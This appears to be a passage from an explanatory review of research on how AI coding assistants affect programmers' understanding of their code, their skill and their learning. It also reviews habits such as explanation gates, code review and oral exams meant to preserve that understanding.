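The other studies measured behavior more directly. In an unplanned analysis by Oertel and colleagues, people took longer to find faults if more of their final program came from the model or if they had copied more of the task description into their requests. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically by sending another request. In Qiao and colleagues' study, the half of participants with higher comprehension scores went back from writing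 code to looking at it an average of 10.8 times, and the other half did so 2.3 times. The lower-scoring half spent 24% of the session looking at Copilot's responses, almost three times as much as the others.

All these findings fit the idea that people learn a program by working on it, but capable programmers may also be more inclined to work that way. The agent users who accepted changes file by file had scored higher on a web programming test before they started. They still did worse on average than the chatbot users, which suggests that reading an agent's changes doesn't fully replace writing the code.

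### What is cognitive debt?

Many developers now call this kind of gap "cognitive debt". Oertel and colleagues trace the term to *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by Kosmyna and colleagues that recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had the weakest neural connectivity, a measure of how closely different parts of the brain work together, and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, although only 18 people took part in that session. In that study, the term meant a decline in a person's own mental engagement.

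Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" in a different sense, to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software. She describes a student team that was building a product quickly and came to a halt in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together.

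The students' first explanation was technical debt, a term that the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 for the extra work that shortcuts in code cause later. The online shop would have technical debt if four files each contained a copy of the shipping rule, because programmers would have to make every change four times. If there is one tidy copy but nobody on the team knows whether it uses the total before or after vouchers, the shop has cognitive debt. Storey adds a third kind, intent debt, which arises when a team doesn't record its goals and reasons. If nobody wrote down why the manager chose $50, neither a new employee nor an agent can find out from the code.

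*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. By this definition, the debt depends on what people plan to do with the program. A prototype that the shop will throw away next week creates almost none, even if nobody has read the code. It would create a lot if the shop decided to keep it and use it to take payments.

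Cognitive debt also differs from skill loss, since even an expert can understand very little of a program that an agent wrote yesterday, and can fix that by studying the program. Some researchers also use "cognitive debt" for declining skills, so it helps to check what a study measured. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with an unfamiliar Python library, for example, was about learning a skill.

### What practitioners say about it

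Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other sources, most of them by people who work in software. The writers mainly blame poor understanding of code on the speed at which it is generated. An agent can produce code faster than a team can work out how it operates, and deadlines give people an incentive to accept it anyway. One wrote, "accepting AI-generated code is effortless. Understanding it takes work." Colleagues also learn less from hurried reviews. The reasons for a decision may exist only in a conversation with an agent and disappear when the session ends.

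The debt can stay hidden while the software works and the tests pass. It tends to show when somebody has to change the code, explain it or repair it after a failure. Practitioners mention developers who avoid certain parts of a system, can't explain code they merged themselves, or paste an error message into a chat before thinking about the cause. Some suggest tracking how long the team takes to recover from failures or how often it withdraws a change because nobody understood it. These figures can rise for many other reasons, and one source concedes that such metrics don't measure understanding directly.

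Practitioners mostly recommend familiar methods for repaying the debt. Developers can walk each other through the code, take turns being responsible for different parts, or restructure a piece of it, which is hard to do without understanding it. One suggestion is for two people to retype a complicated generated algorithm together and discuss it as they go. Other practitioners ask a model to explain the code or quiz them on it. But a team that only reads a model's explanation may feel that it understands the code when it understands little of it, and Storey warns that generated documentation can make the debt harder to notice.

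The review can't show how common cognitive debt is or whether these remedies work. Its search terms included "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so it mostly found people who already thought there was a problem. Many were responding to a blog post Storey published in February 2026, and more of the sources date from that March than from any other month.

### Haven't programmers always used code they didn't write?

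Long before language models existed, programmers used libraries they had never looked inside, copied answers from Stack Overflow and took over systems whose authors had left. Storey accepts this, and adds that no single person has ever needed to understand a whole system. One of the practitioners calls cognitive debt "a human problem that AI amplifies".

Oertel and colleagues' unseen-code condition offers some support for this objection. Participants found more of the faults in the program they had written with the model than in the unseen one, and they took about half as long to find each. So a developer who has just written a program with a chat model is probably better prepared to repair it than one who has inherited a similar program from a stranger. The comparison is rough, because participants had spent about 15 minutes on the first program and had only read a description of the second.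 But that time is part of writing a program with a model, and participants evidently learned something from writing requests and testing the results.

But inherited code often has an author who can answer questions. Suppose five developers each write a fifth of a system by hand. Each may know little about the other four fifths, but every part has someone who wrote it. If each developer has a model write their fifth instead, the person who knows each part best knows somewhat less about it, and no colleague can fill the gap. For a team, the understanding lost compared with self-written code therefore matters more than the understanding gained over unseen code.

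The amount of code matters too. At the speeds in the experiment, a developer could write 1.7 programs with the model in the time needed to write one alone, but would have more code to remember and less time for each part. With an agent, the difference may be much greater. Oertel and colleagues' participants wrote the requests themselves, put the answers into their programs and corrected them until the tests passed. A developer who merges an agent's work after reading only its summary does much less of this, and may know the program little better than someone who has never seen it.

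## Does relying on AI weaken programming skill?

People who use a model to help with unfamiliar code often learn less than people who work alone, but some studies find no difference. It is unclear whether experienced programmers lose skills they already had, because nobody seems to have tested the same programmers before and after long use of AI.

### Learning less and losing a skill

AI could reduce people's general programming skill, as distinct from their understanding of a particular program, in two ways. It could keep them from acquiring a skill they would have built through unaided practice (impaired learning), or it could weaken a skill they already had (skill loss).

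Suppose two similar groups of beginners each score 40 on a programming test. One group practices for a term without AI and then scores 70. The other practices with AI and then scores 55. (Nobody may use AI during the tests, since that would measure the person and the tool together.) Practicing with AI cost the second group 15 points of learning, but its members lost no skill, because their own score also rose by 15. In general:

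impaired learning = score after practicing without AI − score after practicing with AI

skill loss = score before using AI − score after using AI

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, similarly warns that a group that used AI can do worse than one that practiced unaided, even if its skill hasn't declined. Most experiments on AI and programming make this kind of comparison, so they measure learning rather than loss of skill.

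### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied developers who had to learn something new on the job. The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week, had tried AI assistants and had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest.

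Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The first was a timer that prints a message every second while other functions run, and the second was a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could solve both tasks correctly. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

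People who had the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) Developers with one to three years of experience and those with more than seven both did worse with the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on those about reading code.

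People with the assistant were not significantly faster on average. All 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, but some users spent up to 11 minutes writing requests to it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, those with the assistant were significantly faster, and several of those without it got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main experiment. The result on time therefore depends partly on how they set up the tasks and is a poor guide to how much time AI saves at work.

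### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then left the coding to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
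| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Generation, then comprehension | Got the code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

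The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those who worked without it. The four who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored the lowest.

The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't establish which way of using it works best. Curious people may ask more questions and would perhaps have scored well anyway. People who kept asking for repairs may have done so because they understood too little to find the errors. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. Random assignment supports only the overall comparison, 50% against 67%.

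### Why errors may teach

Shen and Tamkin think that the group without the assistant learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. For example, a Trio program pauses with the line `await trio.sleep(1)`. If a beginner leaves out `await`, the program doesn't pause, and Python warns that the operation "was never awaited". Beginners who work out why learn how Trio runs such functions, and will probably recognize the warning next time. They may learn nothing if they paste the warning into a chat and get back a working line.

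This explanation fits the large gap on questions about finding errors. But the experiment varied only whether people had the assistant, not how many errors they encountered, so it can't show that the errors caused the gap.

The quiz came right after the tasks, covered only one library and did not require writing code. Participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to study. These conditions resemble work under a deadline more than a week spent learning a new tool. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to impair learning more than a chat assistant does, because people can use them without thinking through a request.

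### What students remember two days later

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, describe an experiment with a delayed test at the University of New South Wales. Computer science students, most of them beginners, had 30 minutes to complete three functions in C. The analysis covers 29 students who could use ChatGPT and 26 who had only Google, with its AI features switched off.

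| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

For the recall tests, the students answered ten questions about the tasks without seeing their code. Both groups forgot at about the same rate over the two days, so the gap must have arisen during the session. For one question, students had to give a line of code from their own solution. Right after the session, 85% of the students without AI could do this accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT users. Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall any line, compared with one of the 26 other students.

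Some of the experiment's questions were about general concepts, but others tested recall of details of the particular solutions, which isn't the same as programming ability. A good programmer can forget every line of a function and still write it again. The experiment did not include a new programming task without AI, which would have been a better test of what the students could do.

The ChatGPT users also spent less time on the work, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 24.1 for the others. On the third task they spent about half as long as the others, and three finished it in under a minute. Bergh and Vassar point out that their data can't separate the effect of less time from the effect of thinking less deeply. The averages for the ChatGPT users also combine different ways of working. Fifteen pasted in the instructions or starting code and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote code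 themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it.

### Is it only a matter of time?

If people learn less with AI only because they finish sooner, they should learn as much as people without it when both spend the same amount of time. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested this outside programming. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Only some could use AI, but both groups spent about the same time on average.

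The students with access to AI learned more. On a test without AI right afterwards, they scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which scored 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. They had spent slightly less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The advantage faded for the few students who mainly had AI write for them, though they too had chosen how to use it.

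The result shows that AI does not always impair learning, and it makes time a more plausible explanation for the UNSW result. But the finding may not carry over to programming. The tests used multiple-choice questions about the topic, which a student can learn to answer by reading. Someone learning to program needs practice at writing and repairing code, and the model takes over that work.

Total time is also a weak explanation for Shen and Tamkin's result, because their two groups took about equally long. People using the assistant spent less of that time coding and more of it writing requests and reading answers, so how people use their time may matter more than how long they take.

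### Results from schools and universities

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared 69 beginners, aged 10 to 17, who learned to program with or without an AI code generator. According to the summary by Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues in *It's Complicated* (2026), learners with the generator wrote better code during practice. When both groups later worked without it, they did not differ significantly in overall correctness, either right away or a week later.

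With two groups of about 35, the experiment would usually detect a difference as large as Shen and Tamkin's, but it could easily miss a difference half that size. The result therefore makes a large loss unlikely for these learners but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 23 studies of programming, ten of which measured learning, with 1,069 participants in total. To compare different exams, they expressed each result as

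g = (average score with AI − average score without AI) / standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for sample size. The average was 0.14, slightly in favor of AI, but with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47 it was not distinguishable from zero.

That average combines two kinds of exam. In three of the ten studies, the AI group could also use AI in the exam, and the average effect was 0.76. In the other seven, nobody could use AI in the exam, and the average effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Only the second figure measures what students could do without AI. It means the average student who learned with AI would rank at about the 48th percentile of those who learned without it. The interval runs from about the 36th percentile to the 59th, so a modest loss and a modest gain are both possible.

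On the same scale, the losses in Shen and Tamkin's experiment and in the UNSW recall tests were all between 0.7 and 0.8, which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile. The meta-analysis, whose search ended in early December 2025, includes neither experiment.

Part of the difference probably comes from what the studies measured. The two experiments tested what people learned from a single session in which they had no particular reason to study. Students on a course also learn from lectures, exercises and revision, and they know an exam is coming, so AI may spoil one exercise without much effect on the final grade. The tools and teaching also varied between courses, and results differed widely between studies. Six of the ten studies did not assign students at random. All ten involved students or schoolchildren, so they can't show how professionals learn.

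Comparisons without random assignment are hard to interpret because students who get help from AI may differ from the rest to begin with. Mihaylova and colleagues found such a difference in their own web development course. Students who received AI-written feedback in one part of the course were less likely to solve that part's project exercises, but students who received feedback at some point already differed from the others on project steps they had begun before receiving any.

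### Giving up sooner

AI could also slow learning by making people less willing to work through hard problems. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three online experiments with 1,222 people. The tasks were fractions and reading comprehension, not programming.

In the first experiment, some people solved 12 fraction problems with an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

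The researchers acknowledge that this comparison was unfair. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed 43 people from the group without AI but only six from the group with it, because weak participants in the AI group could get answers from the assistant. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%) but was still statistically significant. The gap in skipped problems shrank to three points (10% against 7%) and was not significant. In the third experiment, on reading, people who had used AI solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

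The evidence that people do worse just after losing an assistant is fairly consistent, but the evidence that they give up more often is weaker. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the people without AI. The participants chose how to use the assistant, as they did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

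These results don't show skill loss, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. The people who had asked for answers had practiced less, and they may also have felt that working unaided was no longer worth the effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a task to take. Participants had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers and there was no penalty for wrong ones. The researchers tested them immediately, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. If it lasted, or came back each time a developer had to work without an assistant, the developer could miss a lot of practice.

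### Slower progress on Codeforces

These experiments covered short periods. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, used records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practice programming problems and compete in contests. The site rates each user by how they do against others, much as in chess.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practiced. Programmers working without AI often submit a solution that fails, then look for the bug and try again. Those who paste in a model's solution are more likely to succeed the first time, but less able to fix it quickly if it fails. Yao therefore combined three measures into a score that is higher for users who solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per solved problem, and less often resubmit within 30 minutes of a failure.

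Most of the users had no link to the two elite student competitions that Yao looked at, both of which ban AI. Among the 5,283 of these users who stayed active after ChatGPT's release, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller. The average gain across all active users was 300 points. Among the 1,407 active users who had reached the finals of either competition, there was no clear relationship between score and rating gain.

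Yao calls the shortfall "erosion" but defines the term as slower growth, not loss of existing skill. These users' ratings still rose on average, so the study shows at most impaired learning.

Even that depends on whether the score reflects AI use. Someone who switched to easier problems, or tested solutions more carefully before submitting them, would get a similar score. Yao found that before AI tools existed, better programmers had slightly lower scores, so the score isn't just a measure of skill. But practice habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. Newer users differed most from older ones on fairly hard problems, and not at all on the easiest ones, where a model would have been most likely to succeed. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so some of the ratings may themselves reflect AI use.

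A smaller analysis suggested the opposite. Yao looked at 67 people who joined Codeforces after GitHub Copilot launched and later reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, which supervises contestants in person. Those whose practice had shifted further toward the AI-like pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI keep out people who let it replace their practice, and that those who get through use it to practice more effectively. This is plausible, but the data include no direct record of how anyone used AI.

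School mathematics provides better evidence that the kind of help matters. In a randomized experiment that Yao describes, access to a standard ChatGPT interface raised high-school students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on exams taken without AI. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

### Why an expert might lose skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how the operators of an automated plant mostly watch the machines but have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, and the operators no longer get the practice that would maintain that skill. A developer could end up in the same position if an agent fixes every ordinary bug for a year and then fails on a serious one.

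Trattner cites evidence from aviation that relying on automation can weaken skills. Pilots in automated cockpits got worse at skills they rarely practiced, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures.

A simple model shows how the same lack of practice could affect beginners and experts differently. Let S be a person's skill, P their hours of practice each week, a the skill gained per hour and d the share of skill that fades each week. Then

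change in skill per week = a × P − d × S

Suppose a is 1 and d is 10%. An expert with a skill of 100 who practices ten hours a week gains 10 points and loses 10, so their skill stays the same. If AI cuts their practice to four hours, they gain only 4 points but still lose 10, and fall to 94 in the first week. A beginner with a skill of 10 still improves on four hours a week, but more slowly, reaching 13 after the first week instead of 19.

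These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast programming skill fades. The model also assumes that working with AI teaches people nothing and that all programming is one skill. A developer who reads and corrects an agent's code all day may stay good at both but become slower at writing code from scratch.

### Have experienced programmers lost skill?

A direct test would measure how well experienced programmers work without AI, have some of them use it for months or years while the others don't, and then test everyone again without it. No such study appears to exist. Maier and colleagues list skill loss in experienced developers who adopt AI as one of the subjects that still need long-term research.

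Such a study would now be hard to run. Most professional developers already use agents every week, so it is too late to measure their skill before they started. Few would probably join a group that had to give up AI for a year, because many developers refused to do even individual tasks without it for METR's second trial. Their refusal shows that they value the tools, but it doesn't show that they can no longer program without them.

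The existing long-term studies measure how programmers' work changes. Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analyzed two years of activity in the code editors of 800 developers and found that AI users wrote substantially more code but also deleted significantly more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time and asked how their work was changing. Most felt they were spending less time on the development tasks the researchers asked about, above all on writing code. If the engineers are right, they are losing the most practice at writing code, but neither study tested whether anyone had become worse at it.

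### Evidence from colonoscopy

The nearest evidence on experts comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced such a system. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, either in the three months before the system arrived or in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

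This looks like skill loss, since the doctors had the skill beforehand and the procedures did not involve AI. But there was no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the periods were short. The patients or something else may also have differed between the two periods. For example, once the doctors had the AI system, they may have used it only for certain kinds of patient.

A newer trial in Norway did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial doesn't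 rule out skill loss, because its confidence interval allows a fall to about 23%.

The seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after it was removed. In an analysis that allowed for differences between the doctors, the first and last figures did not differ significantly. So these doctors did not lose skill, but they also didn't clearly gain any over roughly a year and a half in which trainees might expect to improve. The trial had no group that trained entirely without AI, so it can't show whether AI impaired their learning.

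Even a firm answer for colonoscopy might not apply to programming. A doctor who uses AI still moves the camera and examines the whole bowel, and so keeps practicing most of the procedure, while a developer who hands a task to an agent may practice almost none of the skills it requires. But spotting a small growth on a moving image is a narrow visual skill. Programming combines many skills, and developers still use some of them when they direct an agent and check its work.

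## Which habits protect the code and the programmer's understanding?

In one 2026 experiment, beginners who had to explain AI-written code before using it were much better at repairing it later than those who could accept it freely. The evidence for most other recommended habits is less direct. Some, such as using a tool that blocks invented packages, make the program safer without teaching the programmer anything. Others, such as spending an hour practicing without AI, build the programmer's skill but may not improve the product.

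### Seven habits for programmers

| Habit | What it should prevent | What it mainly helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the expected behavior and write tests first | Misread requests, and tests that repeat the code's mistake | The code | Working out the right answers by hand |
| Request small changes | Faults and gaps in understanding that long changes hide | The code and understanding of it | More requests and more reviews |
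| Look up every new package | Invented or malicious packages | The code | A few minutes per package |
| Read and explain a change before accepting it | Code that nobody understands | Understanding of the program | Slower work |
| Ask why the code works | Impaired learning | Understanding and skill | Time, and the risk of a wrong explanation |
| Ask for reasons during review | Knowledge that only one person has, or nobody | The team's understanding | Two people's time |
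| Write some code by hand | Skill loss | Skill | Less output |

All of these habits except the package lookup appear in the practitioner sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed. The practitioners mostly recommend them from experience, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies of whether the habits work in real projects.

### Before accepting any code

One practitioner in the review advises writing down the goals, the constraints and what counts as finished, but not how to implement them. Tests can be part of this description. A developer who decides in advance that three people should pay 34, 33 and 33 cents of a 100-cent bill has a test that the faulty bill splitter fails. Because a person worked out the expected amounts, the test is less likely to repeat an agent's misreading.

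Another practitioner never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Small changes are also easier to undo. The experiment with 385 developers gives this habit some indirect support, because they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. But splitting up the work can hide conflicts between the parts. If one change converts the shop's prices to cents and another compares the order total with 50, each may look right when reviewed alone.

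When looking up a package, a developer should check more than whether the name exists, since an attacker may have registered it. The developer can check who publishes the package, how old it is, and whether the same package appears in the documentation of the service or tool it is meant for.

### Explaining code before accepting it

Some practitioners refuse to merge code they can't explain, and one describes an agent that quizzes developers about a change and blocks it until they can explain it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested a similar rule on 78 students and recent graduates of coding bootcamps. They knew basic JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, the framework they had to use.

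Participants had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One group worked by hand, another could use Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and a third had the same model with an "explanation gate". When people in the third group tried to insert generated code, a window prompted them to explain how it worked and how it handled updates to the application's data. Another model scored the explanation from 1 to 5. If the score was below 3, they received guiding questions and had to try again.

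The participants then lost access to AI, and the experimenter put a bug into their program. The code no longer waited for the server's reply before showing a course as added, so the course could disappear when the user refreshed the page. They had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with the explanation gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the automatic tests | 65.2% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
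| Average time spent building | 88.4 min | 48.2 min | 64.6 min |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate added about 16 minutes to the building time, but people who used it still finished well before those who worked by hand. The two AI groups differed by 38 percentage points in repairs. Because the groups were small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 14 to 63 points. The gate probably helped, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

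The result may also overstate the benefit of the gate, because its question about updates to the application's data concerned the same part of the program that the experimenter later broke. A fault elsewhere, for instance in how the application detects overlapping courses, would have been a fairer test. Sankaranarayanan also acknowledges that the delay may have helped independently of the explaining. The repair task came immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit lasts.

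At first, 72% of participants called the gate annoying or an obstacle, and participants needed 2.4 attempts on average to pass. At work, a developer could simply paste in an explanation from another model. But some people impose a similar rule on themselves. A student quoted in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) described rewriting AI-generated code and making sure they understood it before using it.

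### Asking why

In the group with unrestricted AI, the six people who repaired the fault had asked the model for an explanation an average of 4.2 times while building, compared with 0.4 times for the 20 who failed. This fits Shen and Tamkin's results for people who asked only about concepts. In both studies, participants chose how to use the model, which weakens the evidence.

Programmers may not ask for many explanations unless someone encourages them to. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) found that the students in the study asked for explanations extremely rarely.

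Teachers can train students to ask AI for help with learning instead of solutions, but it isn't clear that better questions lead to better programming. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students on an introductory course to four kinds of this training. The lightest was a two-sentence reminder, and in the most demanding, students wrote their own requests and revised them after automatic feedback. Among the 431 students who completed the study, scores for writing such requests rose by 8 to 51 percentage points, with the largest gains from the most demanding training. The improvement was still there six weeks later, but final exam scores did not differ between the groups. Every group had some training, so the trial can't show how students would have done with none.

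Some AI tools now have learning modes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, discusses two that came out in mid-2025 and notes that nobody had evaluated whether they prevent the loss of understanding that Shen and Tamkin measured.

### Using review to find gaps in understanding

A reviewer who asks only whether the code works may never learn whether its author understands it. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend asking authors to explain their reasoning and assumptions. For the shop's free-shipping rule, a reviewer might ask why the code uses the total after vouchers. If the author doesn't know, Tavantzis and colleagues suggest closing this gap before merging rather than rejecting the change. They also advise against judging individual developers by scores for understanding, because developers might then hide what they don't know.

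Explaining a change during review takes two people's time, but both then know the reasons for it. Some practitioners also rotate reviewers so that more of the team learns each part of the code.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a stricter version for companies that develop advanced AI. The people responsible for a piece of work would have to explain it to independent auditors. If they couldn't, its development would stop until they had corrected the problem. The authors know of no published system for overseeing such companies that requires this.

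### Writing some code by hand

Practitioners suggest several ways to keep writing code without giving up AI. Developers can regularly work without it, try to solve a problem before asking the model, or write the function names and data types themselves and let the model fill in the rest. They can also have the agent suggest code and type it in themselves, although they can still type a line without thinking about what it does.

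Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants believed that the mistakes they made while writing code themselves helped them see where to look for faults later. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, people who had worked by hand repaired the fault most often, but not clearly more often than those who had used the explanation gate. Neither result shows how much practice an experienced programmer needs to keep a skill. The participants who worked by hand also met only 42% of the application's requirements in almost the full 90 minutes, so a team that wrote everything this way would work slowly.

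### A throwaway script and a payment function

No team has time to apply every habit fully to every change. Leaving aside what people learn from it, a check is worth making if

cost of the check < P(fault) × P(the check finds it) × cost of the fault

Suppose a developer wants a script to rename 200 vacation photos and will delete it afterwards. If there is a 10% chance of a fault, a check would find half of such faults, and a fault would waste ten minutes, the check is worth at most half a minute of the developer's time. A fault in a function that refunds the shop's customers might be equally likely but take 100 hours of tracing payments and answering complaints. A check that finds half of such faults would then be worth up to five hours. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the refund function is worth much more checking than the script, even if the model is equally likely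 to get either one wrong.

The developer could run the script on a copy of the folder and look at the new names, with little need to understand the code. But the developer still needs to look up any new package, because a malicious one could steal passwords from the computer even if the script is deleted soon afterward. Even a short script is not low-risk if it erases files or runs on the only copy of them.

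For the refund function, the developer would first write down the rules with the shop's manager, including what happens to vouchers and partial refunds. The tests would cover a refund larger than the payment and the same request sent twice. The change would contain only the refund function and its tests, so that a reviewer could read all of it. Before merging, the developer would explain what happens if the payment company sends the money but its reply never arrives. A program that tries again might refund the customer twice, and someone who has only seen the tests pass may not have thought of this.

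Many developers already make this distinction. Some participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues accepted a weaker understanding of code that was simple, easy to check or not critical. Practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues say that logins, payments, deleting data and changes to database structure need especially close human attention. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day program at Amazon that required two reviewers, documentation and formal approval for changes to about 335 critical systems.

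### Can students explain their own code?

Even before ChatGPT, a program that passed its tests was imperfect evidence that the programmer understood it. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain them.

Teachers can check students' understanding by asking about specific parts of the program they handed in, such as what a particular loop does, and software can generate these questions. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) reports that students who answered correctly also tended to do well on the course, though strong students would be expected to do well at both. *AutoMCQ* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write multiple-choice questions about each student's code. Its developers use it only for practice because the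 questions may be wrong. Students can also paste such questions into a chatbot, so their answers are better evidence of understanding when someone supervises the test.

In an oral exam, the examiner can follow up on a vague answer, but oral exams take a lot of staff time. At *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a workshop on assessment in computing, the most consistent objection to them was scale. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute exams each, which took about 180 staff hours, or 17 minutes per student.

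Sarne and colleagues used language models as examiners. In an operating systems course, 247 students sat in a recorded room and typed answers to three questions about their own code. Most students had up to 16 minutes. The models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average. The students could use AI to write the code, but 75% of the grade depended on the exam and only 25% on the quality of the code.

Exam scores had almost no correlation with code quality (−0.07) but a moderate one with students' average grades across their degree (0.42). So the exam seems to measure something that code quality doesn't. This could be understanding of the program, but also general academic ability or skill at writing explanations. The researchers have not yet compared the exam grades with those of human examiners, an important check before other courses rely on such a system.

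*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes a beginners' course with 96 students. Trained teaching assistants interviewed each student for 15 minutes after every weekly assignment, which took about 24 hours a week in total. The students could use AI as they liked, but the interviews counted for 70% of each assignment grade.

Students pasted in more of their code than the previous year's class, yet their exam scores did not differ significantly from those of the two earlier classes, which had not been allowed to use AI. The interviews may have offset any harm from AI. But the course had also replaced lectures with videos and in-class exercises, and no comparison class had AI without interviews.

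### Hints instead of answers

The best-known evidence that the design of AI help matters is the school mathematics experiment that Yao describes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam, without help, on problems that closely resembled the practice problems.

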